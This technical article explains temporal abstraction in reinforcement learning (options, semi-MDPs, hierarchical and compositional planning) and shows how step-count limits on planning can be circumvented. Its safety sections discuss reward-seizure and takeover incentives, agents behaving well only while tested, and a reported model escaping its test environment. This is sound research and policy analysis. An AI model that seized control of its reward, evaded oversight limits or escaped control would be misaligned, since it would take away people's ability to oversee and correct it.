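# Temporal abstraction and step-count limits on planning

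## Planning depth, covered time and lasting effects

In artificial intelligence, temporal abstraction means treating a long course of action as a single choice. A delivery robot might choose "go to the loading bay" as one decision, and a lower-level controller then works out the thousands of motor commands that get it there. Researchers developed the idea mainly to make planning and learning more efficient. It also matters for safety, because some proposals for keeping AI systems under control limit how many decisions ahead a system may plan, or how many actions it may take before a person steps in. These limits count decisions, but people usually worry about how far into the future a system steers events and how long the results of its actions last.

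### Decisions one step at a time

The standard model of problems like the robot's is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. At each time step, the agent (the decision-maker) observes the state and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only as far as the state records it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

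A primitive action is an action at the finest level the system has, and it lasts exactly one time step. For a robot arm, it could be a set of motor voltages held for a hundredth of a second. The mathematics does not fix the length of a step, so the same formalism also fits a company that decides once a quarter whether to build another warehouse. The modeller chooses how much clock time a step represents, and this freedom causes most of the problems with limits that count steps.

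Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how to convert the discount factor γ into clock time. If γ = 1 − 1/T, the agent acts roughly as if it expected to live for T steps. A γ of 0.95 therefore corresponds to 20 steps, which is two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second and twenty days if each step lasts a day.

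### Looking a few decisions ahead

An agent can plan by trying out courses of action in a model of its environment before it acts in the world. The model consists of the transition probabilities and rewards, or a learned approximation of them. The simplest method is to try every possible sequence of actions. With $b$ actions to choose from at each step and a plan $d$ decisions long, there are $b^d$ sequences, so with ten actions there are 100,000 sequences of five decisions and ten billion sequences of ten. Random outcomes add more computation, since each action may lead to several states.

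Most practical planners therefore use receding-horizon planning. The planner looks $d$ decisions ahead, carries out the first part of the best plan, observes where that has led and plans again from there. A lane-keeping system in a car might choose steering movements for the next two seconds, apply the first tenth of a second's worth and start over. At each round the planner searches for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{d-1}$ that maximise

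$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^d \hat V(s_d)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the planning depth, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $s_d$ is the state where the plan stops. The last term, $\hat V(s_d)$, is the leaf value, an estimate of all the reward after that point. Chess programs plan this way, searching some number of moves deep and then scoring the position they have reached.

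A learned leaf value can make the planning depth almost meaningless as a limit, because it accounts for later reward without deeper search. If $\hat V$ were perfectly accurate, a planner with $d = 1$ would choose as well as one that looked ahead forever. The leaf value is zero in everything below unless the text gives one, which separates the effect of depth from the effect of the estimate. A planner with a leaf value of zero counts only the reward that falls inside its plan.

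A system that replans after each move can also operate for much longer than any of its plans cover. A robot that plans only five seconds ahead can run for a year and make some thirty million decisions. If it is rewarded for every metre it moves north, it may cross a country without ever planning more than a few paces ahead. A step-count limit can therefore mean a cap on planning depth or a cap on the number of actions taken, and a system can satisfy one while breaking the other.

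### Three quantities under one word

"Horizon" has several meanings in this literature. The textbook section *Planning Horizon*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, introduces the planning horizon as how far ahead in time an agent plans. It then classifies agents by how many time steps they look ahead. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and a greedy, or myopic, agent looks only one step ahead. The section's example is a doctor who plans a test and then a treatment. This plan has only two stages, but the test may take an afternoon and the treatment half a year. In the third edition (2023), the section *Agent Design Space* uses "stages" instead of "time steps", which fits the doctor example better.

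Research on language-model agents also uses "time horizon" as a measure of capability. It is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of success, such as half the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, says that researchers use the field's few terms, including this one, so loosely that surveys risk adding noise. If a program reaches the fixed success rate on jobs that take a person a day, its time horizon is at least a day, even if it finishes each job in ten minutes. The figure does not measure how many decisions ahead the program looked or how long the results of its work will last.

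Three quantities need names of their own:

- Planning depth is the number of successive decisions a planner looks ahead.
- Covered time is the time that passes while the agent carries out the decisions in a plan, in primitive steps or on a clock.
- Consequence horizon is how long the effects of an agent's actions last, whether or not it planned for them.

Suppose two planners both have a planning depth of five. One moves a robot arm and makes a decision every second, so its plan covers five seconds. The other runs errands for an office, and each of its decisions is an errand that takes a day, so its plan covers five days, which is 86,400 times as long. If each planner has ten choices at every decision, both search the same number of sequences, 100,000, and both comply with a rule that forbids looking more than five decisions ahead. To cover five days with one-second actions, the arm's planner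 would need a planning depth of 432,000.

A plan's depth and covered time don't determine how long its effects last. The arm could permanently erase the only copy of an archive by pressing a key in the third second of its plan. The errand planner could work for all five days on a seating plan that the staff undo on Monday.

Suppose that erasing the archive and leaving it alone bring the same reward within the five seconds the plan covers. The arm's planner then gives both options the same score. What happens next month doesn't affect that score, so it gives the planner no reason to erase the archive or to spare it. The arm could still erase the archive, and the effect could last long after the plan ends.

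### Why anyone wants a short horizon

Planners limit their depth partly for practical reasons. The number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, and model errors accumulate because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all fifty steps of a run right about 8% of the time. An agent that replans after each move doesn't have to rely on the last steps of a long prediction.

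Planning only a short way ahead also hurts performance. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested language-model agents on CWQ and WebQSP, two sets of questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts. The agents were told where each move led and how good it looked, so ignorance of the environment could not explain a failure. Accuracy fell quickly as questions required more steps, both for agents that took the best-scoring next move and for those that used beam search, which keeps several of the best partial paths. It fell more slowly for agents that looked ahead. The step-by-step methods often picked moves that scored well immediately but did not lead to an answer. Developers who want capable agents therefore have a reason to make them plan further ahead, even if safety researchers would prefer otherwise.

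The argument that short horizons make agents safer is that they remove the motive for some troubling behavior. Many troubling things an agent might do, such as hoarding money or making itself hard to switch off, reduce its reward now and increase it later, so an agent that counts no later reward gains nothing from them. Safety researchers call this short-sightedness "myopia" and treat the extreme case, in which only the immediate reward counts, as a possible design goal.

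*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) describes the danger of long planning horizons. It starts from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it reward. Because people control the reward and may withhold it, an agent that aims to maximise reward has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. The paper identifies particular risk where such agents plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than humans do, and extends the argument to long-term planning agents in general.

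In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen reduced the reasoning to two premises: very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and truly maximising reward requires eliminating threats to it. He called this version "not quite careful enough" and said that a longer argument in one of his earlier papers supports it. That argument has further conditions, including that the agent is able to take over successfully.

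Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward a day while it does what people ask. Seizing control of its own reward would take thirty days, during which it would earn nothing, and would bring in 2 units a day from then on. Over ten days, obedience earns 10 units and the takeover earns 0. Over a hundred days, obedience earns 100 and the takeover earns 140. The two break even at sixty days, so the takeover earns the agent more only if its plans cover more than sixty days. The number of decisions matters only through the time they take. With day-long decisions, the planner needs a depth of sixty-one before the takeover earns more, and with thirty-day decisions it needs a depth of three.

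The article's definition of a long-term planning agent fits this arithmetic because it concerns time. As the interviewer read it out, it covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The definition doesn't specify a number of decisions. It also doesn't specify how many days or years count as "long", so a regulator who adopted it would have to decide. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, likewise describes agents that think and act strategically "over extended periods".

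Cohen grants that plenty of harmless systems might meet the definition. He told the interviewer that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "magnificent", but that nobody has a solid understanding of how to make those. He also doesn't expect testing to distinguish them from the rest. A capable agent given a real chance to escape control during a test may escape, and one that recognises a fake chance has good reason to behave until the test is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

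Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also links long horizons with worse failures. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he compares future systems with a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company. He says future systems with longer-horizon goals would fail "far more ambitiously". This remains a forecast, because the incident involved no comparison between short and long horizons.

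Cohen's own design for a short-sighted agent uses an event as the limit. The agent is sealed in a room with one person and maximises only the reward of the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent might fully understand how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects come too late to change its reward. They still happen, because the person leaves with the advice. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy.

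Other proposals limit the number of actions. In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) objects that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest for a dangerous agent is the computation used to train it. Osogami would instead restrict how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own, which addresses a concern about time with a limit on steps.

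If every decision is a primitive action, a plan of $d$ decisions covers exactly $d$ time steps, so a cap on decisions also caps the time covered. Even then, the cap does not limit how long effects last, since an erased archive stays erased after the plan ends. When one decision can set off many primitive actions, as with the learned skills that researchers call options, we need a separate argument to show whether a cap on decisions still limits the time a plan covers, and whether it limits how long the effects last.

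## Options: actions that last many steps

The option is the most common mathematical description of a decision that sets off many primitive actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest change to the MDP that would let an agent choose courses of action of any length. Their examples range from a muscle twitch to a journey to a distant city. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Comprehensive Guide to Modern Deep RL and Intelligent Systems*, defines an option as the 1999 paper does and calls the framework the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

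### What makes up an option

An option has three parts:

- The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may choose the option.
- The policy $\pi$ picks the primitive actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for every state, the probability that the option stops there.

Sutton and colleagues use the example of an option called open-the-door. Its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. Its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. Its termination condition is met when the door is open. When an agent chooses this option, the policy picks a first movement, which changes the state. The option then either stops, with the probability that $\beta$ gives for the new state, or continues with another movement. The agent makes its next decision only when the option stops, so one decision may cover several hundred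 hand movements.

The policy reacts to what happens along the way. If the knob slips, the policy can grasp it again, whereas a fixed list of movements would continue with the turn even though the hand was empty. Earlier planning research relied on such fixed lists, called macro-operators. Silver and Ciosek (2012) point out in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* that a fixed list can't cover the different things that may happen when outcomes are partly random.

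The initiation set and termination condition also make an option easier to build, because its policy has to cover only the situations where the option can run. For example, an option that docks a robot with its charger can start only when the charger is in sight and end when the robot has docked or lost sight of it.

A primitive action also fits the definition of an option. Its initiation set contains every state where the action is available, its policy always picks that action, and $\beta$ equals 1 everywhere, so it stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose from a single set of one-step and many-step options. If $\beta$ equals 0 everywhere, the option never stops by itself. Silver and Ciosek treat a policy that the agent follows forever as an option of this kind. The definition doesn't limit how long an option lasts, but a designer can add a timeout.

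### Choosing only among options

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is like an MDP, except that its actions take varying amounts of time. Before options existed, researchers developed SMDP theory for systems where events happen at irregular times.

Sutton and colleagues show that an MDP becomes an SMDP if the agent has a fixed set of options, chooses only among them and follows each one until it ends. They prove this by identifying the four parts of an SMDP. The states are those of the original MDP, and the actions are the options. The other two parts are the expected discounted reward while an option runs and the joint probabilities of where it ends and how long it takes. Both depend only on the option and the state where it started, because the original process is Markov and the option's own choices depend only on what has happened since it began.

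An agent that plans with options might make decisions only at steps 0, 7 and 31. Bista gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds. A thirty-second mission then contains 1,000 primitive decisions, but a higher-level controller that chooses a new option every three seconds makes ten.

The theorem treats each option as an indivisible unit, as SMDP theory does with all its actions. The underlying MDP remains available, so a system can also examine the steps within an option, improve the option, or interrupt it before it would normally stop.

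### Predicting where an option leads

A planner's model of an option has to predict rewards and next states, just as its model of a primitive action does. Both predictions have to include discounting because an option can last many steps.

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$ at time $t$, and the option stops after $k$ steps. The number $k$ may be random. The first prediction is the expected reward that the agent collects on the way, with each reward discounted back to the start:

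$$r_s^o = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right]$$

The second prediction combines where the option ends with how long it takes to get there. Let $p(s', k)$ be the probability that the option stops in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. Then

$$p_{ss'}^o = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, p(s', k)$$

Suppose open-the-door takes three steps with probability 0.8 and five steps with probability 0.2, and γ is 0.9. The weight on the state "door open" is 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.70. The door opens every time, but on average the delay reduces the value of everything that follows to 70% of what it would be without a delay. Silver and Ciosek interpret such weights as probabilities. If we imagine that the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step, then 0.70 is the probability that the door opens before the process ends.

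These two predictions together are the option model. They are all a planner needs, which we can see by splitting the future at the moment the option stops. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward. If the agent starts with option $o$, it first collects rewards worth $r_s^o$ on average. It then finds itself in some state $s'$ after $k$ steps, and the rest of the future is worth $\gamma^k V(s')$ as seen from the start. To average this second part, we multiply it by the probability of each end state and duration and add up the results:

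$$\sum_{s'} \sum_{k} p(s', k)\, \gamma^k V(s') = \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o V(s')$$

The duration $k$ has disappeared into the weights. If $O$ is the set of options and $O_s$ contains those available in state $s$, the best value that the agent can achieve by choosing from $O$ satisfies

$$V_O^*(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \Big( \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}^o \, V_O^*(s') + r_s^o \Big)$$

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may come next. The Bellman equation for primitive actions has the same form, with $\gamma\, p(s' \mid s, a)$ as the weight on each next state. A planner can therefore treat an option as one step. It adds each option's reward prediction to the weighted value of its possible end states and takes the highest total, without simulating the actions in between or tracking how long they took. *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning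 With Temporally Abstract Options* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 1998) had already shown that option models can stand in for models of primitive actions in the standard planning methods.

Under a step-count limit, each choice of an option uses one unit of planning depth, whether the option lasts one step or ten thousand. Discounting in this framework still applies at each primitive step. With γ at 0.9, a reward at the end of a twenty-step option is discounted to about 12% of its value, the same as after twenty separate moves.

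### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea with value iteration, a planning method that starts with a guess about the value of every state and improves it in repeated passes. Each pass computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, using the values from the previous pass. After $n$ passes, a state's value is the most the agent can expect from $n$ decisions, with the initial guess as the leaf value. The number of passes is therefore a planning depth, and the experiment shows how much further ahead each extra decision lets the planner look when the decisions are options.

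The environment is a grid of cells divided into four rooms. Each room has two exits, single cells that the paper calls hallways. At each step the agent chooses to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three with probability 1/9, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

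The researchers also wrote eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option takes the agent by a shortest path to one of the room's exits while keeping the chance of accidentally entering the other exit low. It can start anywhere in the room or in the other exit, and it stops as soon as the agent is outside the room, with hallways counting as outside. The planner received accurate models of all eight options in advance. Its initial guess was zero everywhere except at the goal, where it was 1.

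In the first experiment, the goal was in a hallway. With primitive actions only, the region of correctly valued cells grew outward from the goal by one cell per pass, and after two passes most of the grid still had a value of zero. A planner in a distant corner that looked two decisions ahead would have had no basis for choosing between moves. With hallway options only, the first pass gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second did the same for the other two rooms. The values still changed slightly on later passes, but after the second pass the planner already had a complete optimal policy for choosing among the options.

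Each pass also took less computation, because in any cell the planner compared only two available options instead of four moves, and each option usually had two possible end states, while each move had four.

Sutton and colleagues call this a particularly favourable case, because the goal was in a place where some of the options end. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options lead only to hallways and can't reach this goal alone, so the planner used them together with the primitive actions. For the first two passes, accurate values spread one cell at a time through the primitive actions until they reached the nearest hallway. From the third pass on, they spread room by room. By the fourth pass, the values were close to correct everywhere. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had a value above zero by then.

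Four passes are enough because a good route from the far side of the grid takes about four decisions: one option to leave the first room, one to cross the next room, and two single moves to the goal. On the third pass, the planner gave the bottom right corner a value based on a detour up to the hallway above and back down to the goal. On the fourth, it found a more direct route and updated the value.

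The two planners differ only in the actions they can choose from, so the experiment isolates the effect of options. With the goal in a hallway, planning to a depth of two covered two moves for the planner using single-step actions and a trip across the whole building for the planner using options. We can't infer from this how much time a planner would save on a realistic problem, because the grid is tiny and the researchers wrote the options by hand and supplied perfect models.

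### Whether the plans deliver what they promise

Sutton and colleagues show that a planner can skip over the details of individual steps and still calculate a plan's value accurately, as long as the option models are correct. An agent that follows the plan then receives, on average, exactly the value the planner calculated, a property they call value achievement. It holds because a correct option model exactly summarizes what the option does in the original MDP.

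Planners that merge similar states generally have no such guarantee. If a planner treats two cells as one state, but only one of them is next to a door, even the best possible model of the merged state will give wrong predictions for at least one of the cells.

The guarantee covers the best value available from the given options, $V_O^*$, which can be lower than the best value available from primitive actions. In a learning version of the four-rooms experiment, with the goal in the middle of a room, agents that could choose only hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that also had single moves, because they reached the goal only by chance while crossing between hallways. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agents that act at several time scales, describes a similar loss with a door-opening skill. The skill saves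 the agent from working out the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Adding every primitive action to the set of options removes the loss, because the planner can then build any plan available without options, but a larger set takes longer to search.

The models are hard to get right when the agent has to learn them. Klissarov and colleagues argue that options help here as well, because the planner applies a model fewer times over the same period, so fewer errors accumulate. In the earlier example of a fifty-step run, one-step predictions were right for the whole run about 8% of the time. Predictions for five ten-step options would all be right about 77% of the time if each option model were as reliable as the one-step model. That is a large assumption, since each option model has to predict the result of ten steps instead of one. It is most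 plausible for options like the hallway ones, whose policies correct small deviations and end in the same few places whatever path the agent takes.

### When options slow planning down

Adding options doesn't always speed up planning. In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (2013, first presented in 1998), Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues report that the effect depends on the initial value estimates. If these are too high in every state, adding macro-actions to the primitive actions does not reduce the number of passes value iteration needs.

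A planner with macro-actions takes the maximum over more choices than a planner with only primitive actions, so if both start from the same guess, its values are at least as high after every pass. Both converge to the same values, because primitive actions alone can already achieve the best result. Higher values are closer to the final ones if the initial guess was too low, but further away if it was too high, so macro-actions can speed up planning in the first case and slow it down in the second. The four-rooms planner started from zero in a world without negative rewards, so its guess was too low and options could only reduce the number of passes.

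Macro-actions can also reduce the number of passes a planner needs but still make planning slower, because each pass takes longer. In a maze of 121 cells and 11 rooms, Hauskrecht and colleagues measured an average of 0.045 seconds per pass with primitive actions and 0.12 seconds when the planner also had macro-actions for leaving or staying in each room. At those speeds, adding macro-actions saves time only if it cuts the number of passes by more than 60%. Passes were fastest, at 0.019 seconds, when the planner used only macro-actions and considered only the cells at the boundaries between rooms.

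Hauskrecht and colleagues also note that building the macro-actions and their models can take more computation than solving the original problem once. The effort can be worthwhile if the planner reuses the macro-actions. To test this, they moved the goal to 25 random places in each of three mazes. They compared a planner that used only primitive actions with one that used primitive actions in the room containing the goal and macro-actions elsewhere.

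| Maze | Average planning time, primitive actions | Average planning time, with macro-actions | Preparation time | Average cost of resulting routes, primitive actions | Average cost of resulting routes, with macro-actions | Tasks needed to repay preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cells | 1.22 s | 0.96 s | 5.52 s | 5.96 | 6.01 | 22 |
| 66 cells | 2.61 s | 2.04 s | 12.62 s | 8.55 | 9.73 | 23 |
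| 121 cells | 5.94 s | 4.89 s | 24.47 s | 9.96 | 10.72 | 24 |

The macro-actions cut planning time by about a fifth, and the planner had to solve more than twenty tasks to recover the preparation time. The routes were also somewhat worse, by 14% in the middle maze. The gains were modest compared with those in the four-rooms experiment, where the planner did not have to spend time preparing the options and their models.

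*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a review that covers work on macro-actions up to 1999, similarly concluded that macro-actions had by then brought little computational benefit in solving MDPs, except where people could supply good ones by hand. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) examines which options to add to the primitive actions so that value iteration comes within a given distance of the right answer in the fewest passes. It also notes that options that help an agent learn may not help it plan, and vice versa.

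### Building options out of options

Two options in sequence form another option. An agent can choose open-the-door and then cross-the-hall, or a designer can join the two into a single option, leave-the-flat. The combined option can start wherever open-the-door can start. It follows the door policy until the door is open, then follows the hall policy until that option ends. If the door option ends somewhere that the hall option can't start, the combined option stops there. Its policy has to keep track of which part is running, because the same position in front of an open door may call for different movements in the two parts. Sutton and colleagues allow for this by letting an option's policy depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

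The models combine as well. Let $R_1$ list the expected reward of the first option from every starting state, and let $P_1$ be the table of its discounted weights for every pair of starting and ending states. $R_2$ and $P_2$ do the same for the second option. Silver and Ciosek give the model of the combined option as

$$R = R_1 + P_1 R_2, \qquad P = P_1 P_2$$

The combined option's reward is the first option's reward plus the second option's reward from the state where the first ended, discounted for the delay. The weights multiply, so the powers of γ add. With γ = 0.9, if the first option always takes four steps and the second always takes six, the combined weight is 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁶ = 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The planner can calculate this without running either option. The result is itself an option model, so it can be combined into still longer options any number of times.

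Silver and Ciosek turned this into a planning method that builds its own options while it plans. Given a list of subgoals, the planner improves one option model for each subgoal on every pass, and it can use any of the models to improve the others. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle suits this method because solving it for a tall stack involves solving it for shorter ones. To move twelve discs, the player moves the top eleven to the spare peg, then the largest disc, then the eleven back on top of it. The shortest solution for twelve discs takes 4,095 moves.

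Value iteration with primitive moves needed 4,096 passes to solve the twelve-disc puzzle. A planner that first built a fixed set of options and then planned with them needed 1,142. A planner that kept building options out of other options needed 13, and each additional disc added one pass. Pass counts overstate the gain because the composing planner does more work in each pass. It made 272 updates per state, against 4,096 for value iteration, and each update took more computation because it changed a whole row of the model instead of a single value. The planner with the fixed set made 6,926 updates per state, more than value iteration.

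The gain was smaller when moves sometimes went wrong at random. With eight discs, the composing planner made 6,858 updates per state, compared with 10,059 for value iteration, although it still needed only 54 passes instead of 763.

The composing planner's options grow longer as it works, so its number of passes doesn't measure planning depth as it does in ordinary value iteration. By the last pass, the planner has a model of the complete solution, which is itself an option. A planner that starts with this model can choose all 4,095 moves in one decision.

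## How much time a fixed number of decisions can cover

Once a single decision can stand for 4,095 moves, we can't work out how much time a plan covers by counting its decisions. We also need to know how long each decision lasts. Suppose a plan consists of $d$ options that last $k_1, k_2, \dots, k_d$ primitive steps. Its covered time is the sum of these durations:

$$T = k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_d$$

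### The longest option sets the limit

Every option lasts at least one step, so the plan covers at least $d$ steps. If no option can last longer than $k_{\max}$ steps, then no term in the sum exceeds $k_{\max}$, and

$$d \le T \le d \, k_{\max}$$

A plan reaches the upper end when every decision selects an option of the maximum length. For a planner that has only primitive actions, $k_{\max}$ is 1 and the upper and lower ends are equal. For any other planner, a cap on decisions limits the time a plan can cover only if something else limits how long an option can last.

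In the takeover example from the first section, the agent gained from seizing control of its reward only if its plans covered more than sixty days. If a single option can last a hundred days, a planner that looks one decision ahead can pass that threshold. If options have no maximum length, no limit on the number of decisions can guarantee that plans stay within sixty days.

A designer can set $k_{\max}$ with a timeout, which stops an option after a given number of steps whether or not it has finished. Sutton and colleagues point out that the simplest kind of option can't have a timeout. Whether such an option stops depends only on the current state, which doesn't record how long the option has been running. With a timeout, stopping must also depend on the option's history. The end of an episode also stops any option still running, so a plan can't cover more than the time left in the episode.

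The hallway options in the four-rooms experiment have no timeout. They usually take a few steps, but each move has a one-in-three chance of going in the wrong direction, and repeated wrong moves can keep the agent in a room for any number of steps.

An option that stops with the same probability at every step is the simplest case to calculate. If that probability is 0.01, the option is still running after $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$, and it lasts 1/0.01 = 100 steps on average. It lasts longer than 300 steps about 5% of the time and longer than 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 runs. A plan of five such options covers 500 steps on average and has about a 3% chance of covering more than 1,000.

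A cap on decisions still limits the average time covered here, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it gives no limit that holds on every run. A rule for such a system would have to either accept a small probability of exceeding the time limit or require a timeout.

An agent may also abandon an option early. Sutton and colleagues describe agents that compare, at every step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of switching to another, and switch when that looks better. This shortens options that turn out badly, but an option can still run for as long as continuing looks best. Checking at every step also makes decisions harder to count, because each check is a choice. A count of choices might reach several hundred while the agent carries out a plan only one decision deep.

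### Levels within levels

Researchers often arrange macro-actions in levels, and each added level multiplies the length of the longest macro-action. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) trained such agents with a method called Hierarchical Actor-Critic. Each level above the bottom one picks a subgoal for the level below it to reach. In one example, a simulated ant walks through several rooms to a goal. The top level receives the goal and picks a state on the way to it, the middle level picks a nearer state, and the bottom level picks the primitive actions, which are torques at the ant's joints.

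Each level has at most $H$ attempts to reach its goal, and each attempt is one choice at that level. When the level succeeds or runs out of attempts, the level above picks a new subgoal. The bottom level can therefore take at most $H$ primitive actions before it hands back control. The level above it can make $H$ choices, each worth up to $H$ actions, so it covers up to $H^2$. With $L$ levels, the whole agent covers up to

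$$H^L$$

primitive steps. With $H = 5$ and three levels, that is 125 steps, and one decision at the top covers up to 25 of them. The levels in this method use learned policies to pick their subgoals and don't search through sequences of choices. The same arithmetic applies to a planner that looks $H$ decisions ahead at each level.

In experiments with simulated robots, Levy and colleagues set $H$ to 10 for three-level agents, which allows up to 1,000 primitive actions per episode. For two-level agents, they generally set it between 20 and 30, which allows a maximum of 400 to 900. The three-level agents thus had at least as much time, although none of their policies had to learn a sequence longer than ten choices. In every task, they succeeded more often than the two-level agents, which did better than single-level agents.

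The bound $H^L$ requires a cap on the number of decisions at every level. Levy and colleagues also give a version of their method for problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the top level keeps picking subgoals until it reaches the task's goal. Each top-level decision still covers at most $H^{L-1}$ steps, but the agent can make any number of them.

An agent with $H = 5$ and three levels can make 5 decisions at the top, 25 in the middle and 125 at the bottom, or 155 in all. If a step-count limit applies only to the top level, a limit of five decisions lets the agent act for 125 steps. If it applies to all levels together, the agent reaches the limit slightly sooner than an agent without levels, which would make 125 decisions in the same time. A limit on decisions therefore has to specify which levels it counts.

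The cap $H$ limits how long the lower level works towards a subgoal, but it doesn't by itself stop the upper level from picking subgoals too far away to reach in that time. Levy and colleagues address this by occasionally testing subgoals. When the lower level misses a tested subgoal, the upper level receives a penalty of $-H$, compared with $-1$ for an ordinary choice that has not yet reached the goal. Without these tests, the upper levels always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. The lower level still stopped after $H$ attempts, so the limit on the time covered held, but the agent performed worse.

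Levels also reduce the work of searching. Suppose a planner has three levels, with four choices for each decision, and looks five decisions ahead at each level. Each search then considers $4^5$ = 1,024 sequences. To fill in a plan of 125 primitive actions, the planner searches once at the top, five times in the middle and 25 times at the bottom, for a total of 31 searches and 31,744 sequences. Searching every sequence of 125 primitive actions would mean considering $4^{125}$, or about $2 \times 10^{75}$.

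The number of searches grows in proportion to the length of the plan when the plan is built in levels, but the number of sequences grows exponentially without them. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* proves that planning in levels can reduce an exponential search space to a linear one, under assumptions it describes as difficult to guarantee in general. The calculation above assumes that the lower levels can reach every subgoal within five decisions. If they can't, the planner has to go back and search for other subgoals, which reduces the saving.

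### Options made from earlier options

A designer fixes the number of levels in such a hierarchy in advance. A planner that saves its plans as new options can keep extending its reach. Suppose a planner may look only five decisions ahead, and its only actions at first are primitive. In the first round, it finds a useful five-step plan and saves it as an option. In the second round, it joins five such options into one that lasts 25 steps. If it continues in this way and each option ends where the next can start, the longest option after $n$ rounds lasts $d^n$ steps, where $d$ is the planning depth. A plan made of $d$ of these options covers

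$$d^{\,n+1}$$

steps. With a depth of five, a plan covers 15,625 steps after five rounds and about 49 million after ten. If each step lasts a second, that is a little over four hours after five rounds and more than a year and a half after ten. The planner has not looked more than five decisions ahead in any round.

Joining an option to itself doubles its length. Silver and Ciosek designed their planner to allow this, and they describe it as repeatedly squaring the option's model. Twelve doublings turn a single move into an option of 4,096 moves. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each extra disc, so their planner needed only one more pass per disc.

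They also tested the planner on a grid built from smaller grids. The smallest version has three cells on each side. Each larger version joins nine copies of the previous one through doorways, so the fourth is 81 cells wide. The goal is in one corner, and γ is 0.9. The number of passes through all the states was as follows when every move worked as intended:

| Width of grid | Passes with single moves | Passes when the planner builds options from options |
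|---|---|---|
| 9 cells | 22 | 10 |
| 27 cells | 70 | 14 |
| 81 cells | 214 | 24 |

Each time the grid became three times as wide, the planner with single moves needed about three times as many passes, while the composing planner's count less than doubled. On the largest grid, the composing planner made 44 updates per state and the single-move planner made 214, although each of the composing planner's updates took more computation. When 5% of moves failed, the counts were 90 and 239, respectively.

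Composition needs subgoals so that the planner can choose which plans to save. If the leaf value is zero and there is no reward within five steps, all plans score the same. Silver and Ciosek supplied the subgoals themselves. They used 37 for the twelve-disc puzzle, one for each pairing of a disc with a peg and one for the overall task, and they used the doorways for the grids. With poorly chosen subgoals, a planner might save options that lead nowhere useful, and it could cover more time without producing better plans.

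A rule that caps planning depth in each round doesn't stop this growth unless it also caps the length of saved options or counts each saved option as the number of primitive actions it contains.

### Two rewards at different distances

A small example shows how longer options change what a planner chooses. A robot stands in a building laid out as a grid, and each primitive action moves it one cell north, south, east or west. There is a reward of 1 in a side room three moves away and a reward of 10 at the far end of a long corridor, sixty moves away. The episode ends when the robot collects either reward. The planner has a perfect model of the building, a planning depth of five and a leaf value of zero. Rewards are not discounted for now (γ = 1).

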